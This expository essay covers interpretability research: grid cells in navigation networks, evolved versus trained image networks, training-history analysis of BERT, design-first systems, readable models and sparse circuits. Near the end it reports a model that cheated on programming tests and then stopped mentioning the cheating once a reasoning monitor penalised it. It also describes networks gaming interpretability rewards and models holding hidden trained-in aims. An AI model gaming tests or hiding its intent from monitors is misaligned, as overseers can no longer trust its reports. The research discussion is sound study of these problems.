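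The form of the targets mattered most. Lattices emerged when each output unit had to be active in a particular bump around its own location, with a ring of inhibition around the bump. Grid cells did not appear when the target was a simple bump, or when the networks had to output coordinates or a distance and an angle.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already published a theory that helps to explain this. Roughly, training strengthens whichever repeating waves of activity are strongest in the targets. In one dimension, and up to a constant factor, the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is

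F(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2),

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the bump, and α_I and σ_I are those of the wider inhibition subtracted from it. Let the bump have height 1 and width 1, and the inhibition height 0.5 and width 2.

| Frequency k | Simple bump | Bump with inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same activity everywhere) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
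| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

For the simple bump, the strongest "wave" is uniform activity. With inhibition, the strongest wave has k close to 1, so the activity repeats at regular distances. Waves in three directions, 60 degrees apart, add up to a triangular lattice. The distance between its points depends on the widths the researchers choose for the formula. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that wider targets gave grids with wider spacing. They also found only one spacing in almost every network, whereas a brain has several, each about 1.4 times the next smaller one. When they made the targets more like real place cells, with several bumps of different sizes, the networks tracked their position just as accurately but had no grid cells.

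Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that all this agreed with their theory. They wrote that grid cells emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and don't when it predicts their absence. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that this conceded their main point, because the theory is about the targets, not path integration. Networks that only reproduce such targets, without any information about movement, can develop grids too.

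They also disputed how robust the effect is. The reply had tested bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer and colleagues had tested widths from 8 to 20 and seen the grids disappear. In another search, one of the 1,086 runs using targets for which the theory allows grids did better than the networks with the favoured targets. Two runs with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did poorly.

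So both sides accept that the shape of the targets matters, and the explanation "it has grid cells because it learned to navigate" leaves out a necessary part of the cause. Researchers had to retrain networks with other targets to discover this, because examining a network with grid cells, however closely, could not have revealed it. Retraining does not show whether a network uses its grid-like units to track its position, which would require intervening on the network as it runs.

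The dispute also bears on the evidence from vision. An earlier study found that networks trained on the favoured targets predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did, although these networks lacked some basic properties of the real system. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the prediction method partly explains this accuracy. Researchers predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the network's units, so a network whose units vary in more independent ways gives them more to combine. Such networks did predict better in their data, and other groups found the same pattern in monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues warned at first that the correlation was not yet strong evidence. If they are right, accurate predictions of brain activity are less of a coincidence than Cao and Yamins assumed, although the failure of Cao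 and Yamins's control networks would still need an explanation.

### Two networks that draw one skull

The navigation networks had different targets, so perhaps it isn't surprising that they differed inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give effectively the same output for every input they can receive. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns a colour, so running it on all the pixels draws a picture. Drawing each hidden neuron's values in the same way shows how the image builds up from layer to layer.

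One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 images at a time and chose which ones to breed. The site mutated the networks behind the chosen images and showed the results, and nobody had to aim for any particular picture. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent.

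Inside the Picbreeder network, the pictures become symmetrical in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight can make the mouth taller or the skull wink. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork with no symmetry until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape of both halves of the face, is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

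An engineer might explain that the network works out one half of the skull and uses it for both halves. This explanation would be roughly right for the Picbreeder network and wrong for the other, but no one could tell that from the outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs as equivalent to an observer but not under intervention.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw, but they call their own setting a toy domain and don't claim that gradient descent always has this effect or that other methods avoid it. They also considered whether the trained network might look tidy if described in other terms, as happened with modular multiplication. The difference remained when they tried combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, and random directions instead of single weights.

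There are further reasons not to generalise. The two networks differ in much more than the use of gradient descent. Picbreeder's networks grew from small ones, its algorithm picked the layout and the type of each neuron along with the weights, and people chose the parents. Visitors who kept choosing images with interesting offspring may have favoured networks in which a small change still gives a recognisable picture. The trained network was given the evolved layout without the evolved weights. It was also trained on every pixel, so there were no unseen inputs on which reusing one half of the face for the other could have helped. By contrast, the network that learned modular addition was trained on only 30% of the sums, and gradient descent on a fixed objective led it to the compact circles of the clock algorithm.

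The evidence about language models is weaker. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects. But a single adding mechanism would make the same mistake if an earlier step gave it a wrong number. They also say that newer models may answer correctly and still have this flaw. That is possible, but only evidence from inside those models could support it.

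The skulls show that how a network came about can greatly affect how it works. But the difference is in the weights, so someone given both networks without labels could tell them apart by changing a few weights, without knowing which one came from Picbreeder.

### Checking a story against training

Naomi Saphra thinks that researchers rely too much on the finished network. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that most of her colleagues ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares explanations that ignore training with an old European belief that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. Because people did not know how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved, they could not easily see that the bird was being tricked.

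Saphra thinks causal tests on a finished network don't remove the problem. If switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron may be important for French, or it may interact with so many other parts that switching it off puts the network into a state it can't handle. The selective neurons in image networks also looked important, but when researchers prevented them from forming, performance improved. She recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

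She gives an example from her own work, in which her co-authors trained the same kind of text classifier many times and found that the results fell into clusters that handled new texts differently. They suspected that training runs got trapped in one cluster or another, but the runs in the worse cluster might have been slower ones that would eventually reach the better cluster. In checkpoints saved during training, they saw that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some others did cross over. Because their suspicion was about training, no analysis of the finished classifiers could have confirmed it.

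Saphra notes two limits to her proposal. First, researchers have to intervene to establish causes. Watching a network develop is not enough, just as waiting for resistant bacteria to turn up does not show what antibiotics do to them. Second, some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a text has a certain property.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, made such an intervention during training. They used BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden from it. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. To predict a hidden "nests", for instance, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appears suddenly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Right afterwards, BERT gets much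 better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The order of events suggests that the attention leads to the grammar. To test this, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(i, j).

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, promoted it throughout, or suppressed it only at the beginning. The results below are averages of three runs after 100,000 steps.

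| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither the attention nor the grammar showed its usual jump, and the final score on the grammar test was lower. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the benefit faded with longer training. They think early syntactic attention crowds out another useful strategy, which appears at about 6,000 steps if the attention is suppressed. When they continued the suppression well beyond that point, syntactic attention never jumped, even after they stopped suppressing it.

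Among ordinary networks trained with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar, so comparing them would have suggested that this attention doesn't matter. The intervention is much stronger evidence that it does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the heads' grammatical organisation. The penalty discourages BERT from attending to "ugly" and "builds" for any reason, and those words would help even a system without any grammar guess "nests". Penalising attention to equally informative words that have no grammatical connection to the hidden word would help separate the effect of grammatical organisation from the effect of attending less to useful words.

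### When history corrects a mechanism and when it replaces one

If somebody typed in the weights of the trained skull network by hand, the network would still be a patchwork, but gradient descent would no longer be the reason. Such a change makes claims about a network's history false without affecting claims about its mechanism.

Knowing a network's history can still help researchers correct a story about its mechanism, by suggesting a rival they can test on the finished network. The early appearance of selective neurons raised the possibility that they were leftovers. In CoinRun, the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the training levels, so anyone who knew this had a reason to test the agents with the coin elsewhere. The training data are often the best guide to where a network's behaviour remains unsettled, because two mechanisms that agree on every training example do equally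 well in training. But the researchers still had to run the agents to find out what they would do when the coin moved.

People substitute a historical fact for a mechanism when they stop before that last step. For instance, "It learned from solved sums" is equally true of a network that uses the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm. Timing during training can mislead in the same way. Induction heads appeared at the same time as in-context learning improved, the kind of coincidence Saphra recommends looking for. Yet in large models, they contribute little to learning from examples in the prompt.

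The syntactic heads have better support, because there is evidence from both the finished network and its training. Earlier researchers had found that removing such heads from a finished network did more damage than removing others, and Chen and colleagues found that BERT handled grammar worse when the attention could not develop. The removal result alone could have meant that the heads were so entangled with other parts that any network would suffer from losing them, and the training result alone would have left open that the heads helped BERT learn grammar and then were no longer used.

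## Explanations written afterwards and explanations built in

Interpretability researchers usually start with a finished network and look for a story that fits it. Alex Flint thinks this is the wrong order. In *Search versus design*, he argues that people should build a system and its story together, and pass over systems that work well but don't allow a simple and accurate story. His argument has four steps:

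1. To trust a sophisticated system, people need a simple and accurate story about how it works. Testing is enough only for simple systems.
2. Training doesn't favour networks that allow such a story.
3. Finding a story for a network that already exists is much harder than shaping the network so that a story fits.
4. Engineers should therefore make the two together. Training improves with more computing power and human design doesn't, so they also need to automate design, which nobody yet knows how to do.

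To support the claim about trust, Flint points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft based partly on tests and partly on the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works. For the claim about training, he imagines going through every valid Python program. Nearly all would be too tangled for any software company to accept, and he presumes the same is true of the networks that an architecture allows. A few of these networks may be neatly organised inside, but a training step that takes no account of organisation will probably lead away from them.

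People form false explanations of designed systems too. While writing a script to set up projects on Google's cloud service, Flint got error 403 because the project didn't exist yet. By convention, 403 means that the user lacks permission. Flint hadn't read the documentation on this point and assumed that the service followed the convention, so he spent some time changing how the script logged in. He found the mistake by trying names of projects that did and didn't exist, which is the same kind of experiment that researchers run on networks.

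### When tests are enough

One commenter on the essay said they would trust Flint's sorting network more than a person if it had passed several million tests and future lists would resemble the test lists. A short calculation supports this, and it doesn't require knowing how the network sorts. If a network gets a fraction p of lists wrong, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in a million and n = 3 million, this is about 5%, so a network that passes all three million tests probably has an error rate below one in a million. But a company that sorts a billion lists could still get hundreds wrong, and the calculation doesn't cover lists longer than any in the tests.

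Flint replied that some properties have to hold at every step, such as that no AI action should push the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive. He thinks people can be sure of such properties only by looking inside the system. The commenter doubted that the danger lies in single outputs, because a system would not rethink its goals before every small action. It seemed more likely that its motivation would change in some strange situation, or drift away from what people want as the world changed. People accept similar risks with human assistants.

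Both worry about situations unlike the tests, where the commenter's own condition no longer holds. A further test can still reveal a problem without any explanation of how the system works inside, as it did in CoinRun, but researchers have to know what to vary. They can get ideas from a good account of a mechanism or from looking at the training data.

### Search can produce separate parts

Another commenter objected that evolution is also a search, and people partly understand the animals it produced. Even someone who knew only that an animal consists of trillions of tiny machines produced by evolution could look inside and recognize a tube for food with organs attached, bones for support, muscles that pull and tendons that transmit the force. Others replied that this understanding doesn't go very deep, since much of medicine still consists of trying things and keeping what seems to help.

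Another objection in the comments was that search can produce modular systems, whose parts work fairly independently. The comment quoted *Evolution of Modularity*, a post based on a chapter of Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology. Researchers can divide a network of proteins into parts with an algorithm and check statistically that the parts are real. They can also fuse a piece of one protein to another without the piece losing its function, and make bacteria follow a different chemical by swapping their receptor circuit. Another post about the textbook, *Book Review*, quotes Alon's view that cells didn't evolve to be comprehensible, yet follow simplifying principles that let people understand them. A reader pointed out a selection effect, since a textbook will mostly include mechanisms that someone already understands.

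The goal of a search can affect whether it produces separate parts. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, z and w. In one version of the task, the circuit had to output 1 when x differed from y *and* z differed from w. In the other, only one of the pairs had to differ, though both could. When the task stayed fixed, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear parts. When the researchers kept switching between the two tasks, it found circuits with one part for each pair of inputs and another that combined the results. After each switch, only the combining part had to change.

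The parts evolved because they made adaptation easier, and nobody had selected the circuits for readability. So Flint's claim about training is right if it means that an ordinary loss doesn't reward comprehensibility, but that doesn't mean trained networks must be tangled. The evidence from networks is mixed. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for dogs' heads, but the network that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull is a patchwork. Flint accepts that networks may be modular, but he thinks people also need stories about what the modules do.

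Even if Flint is right, engineers may have no competitive way to build things as he suggests. In the discussion of *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that it is completely unclear whether automated design would beat search. He preferred to prepare for a future in which people rely on search, and would turn to design if that preparation looked hopeless. A comment on Flint's essay, drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, likened his proposal to existing ones in which a person supervises an AI system, which would naturally produce a story for the person to check.

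### Being the cause of a system and being true of it

Christiano also asked whether a system works because of its story or because of its evaluation. If an engineer uses a theory of loads to work out how thick a beam must be, the beam works because of a story. A network works because of evaluation, since training kept adjusting its weights until it scored well. Christiano added that most things work partly for both reasons, since designers test and revise their work, and that some things work because they resemble earlier things that worked.

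An explanation written after training clearly isn't the reason a network works. Christiano argued that searching for a network and a story together wouldn't change this. If a search tries many pairs and keeps the one with the best combined score, the network in that pair works because it scored well, and the story just happened to come with it. He suggested that this might be just as bad for safety as a story written later.

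Flint answered that an instruction manual isn't what makes an air conditioner work. The manufacturer may even have written the manual after building the machine. The manual only has to describe accurately how the machine works.

Whether a story helped to produce a system is a separate question from whether it is true of that system. Suppose builders follow an architect's drawing, but a plumber puts one pipe somewhere else. The drawing helped to produce the house but is wrong about the pipe. A surveyor's plan made years later can show the pipe in the right place, even though it played no part in producing the house.

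Christiano's distinction still matters for how much confidence a story deserves. The engineer used the theory of loads to choose the beam's thickness, so can use the same theory to predict what a heavier lorry would do to it. A network's training score doesn't allow such predictions, so someone who writes the story afterwards needs other evidence that it is true. Flint agreed that a search over pairs wouldn't provide this evidence, and asked what criterion a search could use to test whether a story was faithful. He would rather have a process that builds the system piece by piece and adds to the story at each step.

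Researchers have since found a partial answer to his question. They can use interchange interventions to reject a false story about a network's steps, and they can sometimes use a story to prove how accurate a network is. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the account of card shuffling as arrows in space to prove that about half the networks had an accuracy close to 100%, although the account played no role in training any of them. So researchers can use a story to prove what a network will do even if the story isn't the reason the network does it. Those networks had only 14,400 possible inputs, and nobody has done anything similar for a whole large language model.

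### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by not using models that need a separate explanation. In 2019, she argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. One of the examples in *Search versus design* is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

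- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules are the model, so they describe it faithfully by definition. An explanation of a black box can be as faithful only if it matches the box in every case, and then it could replace the box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant doesn't know which group they are in.

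Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. Test data are limited, so small differences in accuracy may not be real. With 1,000 test cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a model that scores 79% may be just as good. A data set usually leaves many models this close to the best one, and Rudin argues that at least one of them is likely to be interpretable. Finding it can require difficult algorithms, but researchers only have to develop those once. Flint concludes that the real trade-off is between interpretability and ease of implementation.

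The argument is more convincing for a table of ages and prior offences than for photographs or text. No one has found a short list of rules that identifies a dog in a photograph. For images, Rudin suggests prototype networks, which let people see which training pictures a prediction relies on. But the early layers, which extract the features that later layers compare, remain opaque. Flint also thinks she asks for too much simplicity. People can understand a hammer by looking at it and a 3D printer with the help of a manual. He would accept complicated models as long as each came with an accurate manual.

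People can also tell a false design story about readable rules. Someone might say that the list flags young men because they are impulsive, but it contains nothing about impulsiveness. Someone else might call it a predictor of crime, when it predicts arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. The rules specify the steps but not the reason for the age limits, and the list would make the same predictions if its author had chosen those limits arbitrarily.

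Post hoc methods remain popular because they work on models that people already have. Flint mentions Shapley explanations, which divide a prediction among the inputs. When both bits are on, the network that compares two bits outputs 1, compared with an average of ½ over all four inputs. If the bits are independent, the method gives each bit half of the extra ½, or ¼. Shapley explanations use only the outputs, so they would be the same for a network that worked as story B describes.

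In 2024, Oh defended post hoc methods as tools for science. A researcher who trains a model on medical records may want to learn about a disease rather than about the model. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can help with this if the researcher remembers that it is approximate and tests what it suggests. For instance, if it suggests that a protein matters, a laboratory can study the protein, and the result won't depend on whether the explanation matched the model. This is a good defence of post hoc methods for research, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know why the model recommended a treatment, because the laboratory's result doesn't show how the model used the protein.

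### Making the story true

Instead of looking for a story that fits a network, researchers can train the network to fit a story. In 2018, Mike Wu and colleagues tried this with medical predictions. They wanted networks that people could approximate with a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

L_total = L + λ·Ω(w).

Ω(w) is the average number of questions a tree needs to imitate the network with weights w, and λ sets how much this number counts. If half the patients need one question and the other half need three, Ω is 2. Ω doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so training has no slope to follow. The researchers therefore trained a second network to estimate Ω from the weights, and used the slope of that estimate.

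*Search versus design* calls the result disappointing. On one yes-or-no task, the network and its tree gave opposite answers on about 10 to 15% of test examples. Even complete agreement would not have shown that the tree explains how the network works, because the penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so nothing encouraged the network to use the tree's questions internally.

Interchange intervention training pushes a network's internal workings to match a program. Researchers make the swaps during training and add a loss term that measures the distance between the network's output and the program's answer after the same swap. If the trained network matches the program on every possible swap, training has made the design story true.

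A network could pass these swap tests and still compute part of its output in components that the program leaves out. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped values in those components and penalised the network if its output changed.

Researchers can even build a network without training it. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the share of letters so far that are x. It marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the text "x a x x", the outputs are 1, ½, ⅔ and ¾. An attention head can do the averaging, and the compiler gives each step its own place in the network. This transformer works because of its design story, in exactly Christiano's sense.

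Someone has to know the program first, so the method doesn't help with tasks that people can do only by training a network. Compiled weights are also unusually tidy, so Gupta and colleagues used their stricter training to produce InterpBench, a collection of networks that carry out known programs with weights more like those of ordinary trained networks. Researchers can use it to test circuit-finding methods, which explain networks after training, by comparing the circuit a method finds with the one built in.

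In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a less specific constraint. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They didn't specify which algorithms the models should use. Then they removed as much of a model as they could without spoiling its performance on a simple task, and studied what was left.

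One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit had one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second signal to the end of the text, where the model needed it. An engineer might well have designed the circuit this way, but here the researchers could trace nearly every connection, and they checked the circuit by removing parts of it.

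On average, the circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. But at a given model size, forcing more weights to be zero made the model less capable. Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping larger ones interpretable. The smaller circuits support Flint's claim that a network shaped to be explained is easier to explain. The lower capability and extra computation count against Rudin's hope that models can be made readable with little sacrifice, at least for language and with present methods.

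### Rewarding networks for looking understandable

Evan Hubinger pointed out in a comment on Flint's essay that researchers can build any post hoc method into training by scoring a network on how well the method explains it and including that score in the loss. One version he mentioned is relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer inspects the network with interpretability tools and training uses the overseer's verdict.

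Training may improve the score without making the explanation true. Suppose someone wants the two-bit network to work as story B describes, and rewards it whenever a probe can find a detector of "a without b" inside. Training could increase the reward by adding the idle neuron h3, which detects "a without b" but has no effect on the output. The network would then appear to fit story B but still work as story A describes.

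A reward based on swaps would not have this flaw, because swapping the value of h3 changes nothing. But if the researchers allow any translation between the network's numbers and the story's values, story B passes as soon as h3 exists. A score is safe to train on only if a network can't raise it without using the steps in the story, and researchers rarely know in advance whether that is true.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a real case in 2025, though it involved written reasoning instead of internal numbers. They trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. At first, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning by penalising the model when it revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of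 this training, the model still cheated much of the time but no longer wrote that it was going to, which made its reasoning a worse guide to what it was doing.

As a precaution, researchers can keep some tests out of training. If a network does well on the measure used in training but badly on a different measure of the same thing, they have reason to suspect the explanation. This stops working if they keep adjusting the training until the second measure looks good too.

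### Specifications written before training

Developers of language models also write design stories in advance. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe how their models should behave and why. These documents explain choices that people really made. When OpenAI writes that it wants a model to be honest with users, that is good evidence of what OpenAI wants, but it doesn't show whether the finished model is honest. A specification also contains no claims about attention heads or circuits that researchers could check against the weights.

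Developers use specifications in training, so a specification can help make a model match its description. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described teaching models the text of safety rules and training them to reason from those rules before answering. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that such documents can have an effect, since models behaved differently after training on invented documents about what graders and users prefer.

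A model that can recite a rule doesn't necessarily follow it, and even if it follows the rule in ordinary cases, it may do so only to get a good grade. Researchers can test for this by changing what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. They can also look for aims that no specification mentions, such as those researchers deliberately trained into a model that believed reward models prefer recipes with chocolate.

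A specification may describe a model that cannot exist, because its principles can conflict. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating situations that force a choice between two principles, such as assuming that a user means well and avoiding harm. They gave these situations to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found more than 70,000 in which the models' responses differed strongly. They also checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Situations in which all five broke it were 5 to 13 times as common where responses differed strongly as where they did not. Sometimes no response could satisfy both principles. The other AI models that judged the responses often disagreed about whether a response followed the rules, which suggests that part of the problem was vague wording.

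Developers' own tests can reveal the same gap between a stated aim and a model's behaviour. The Model Spec tells models to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. If a developer found before release that a model didn't reliably stay within that scope, the result would show that the stated aim describes the model's behaviour poorly, but it wouldn't explain why. The model might have misjudged where its authority ended, or represented the limit correctly and gone past it anyway. To find out which, researchers could look for a representation of the limit inside the model, change it, and see whether the model stops somewhere else.
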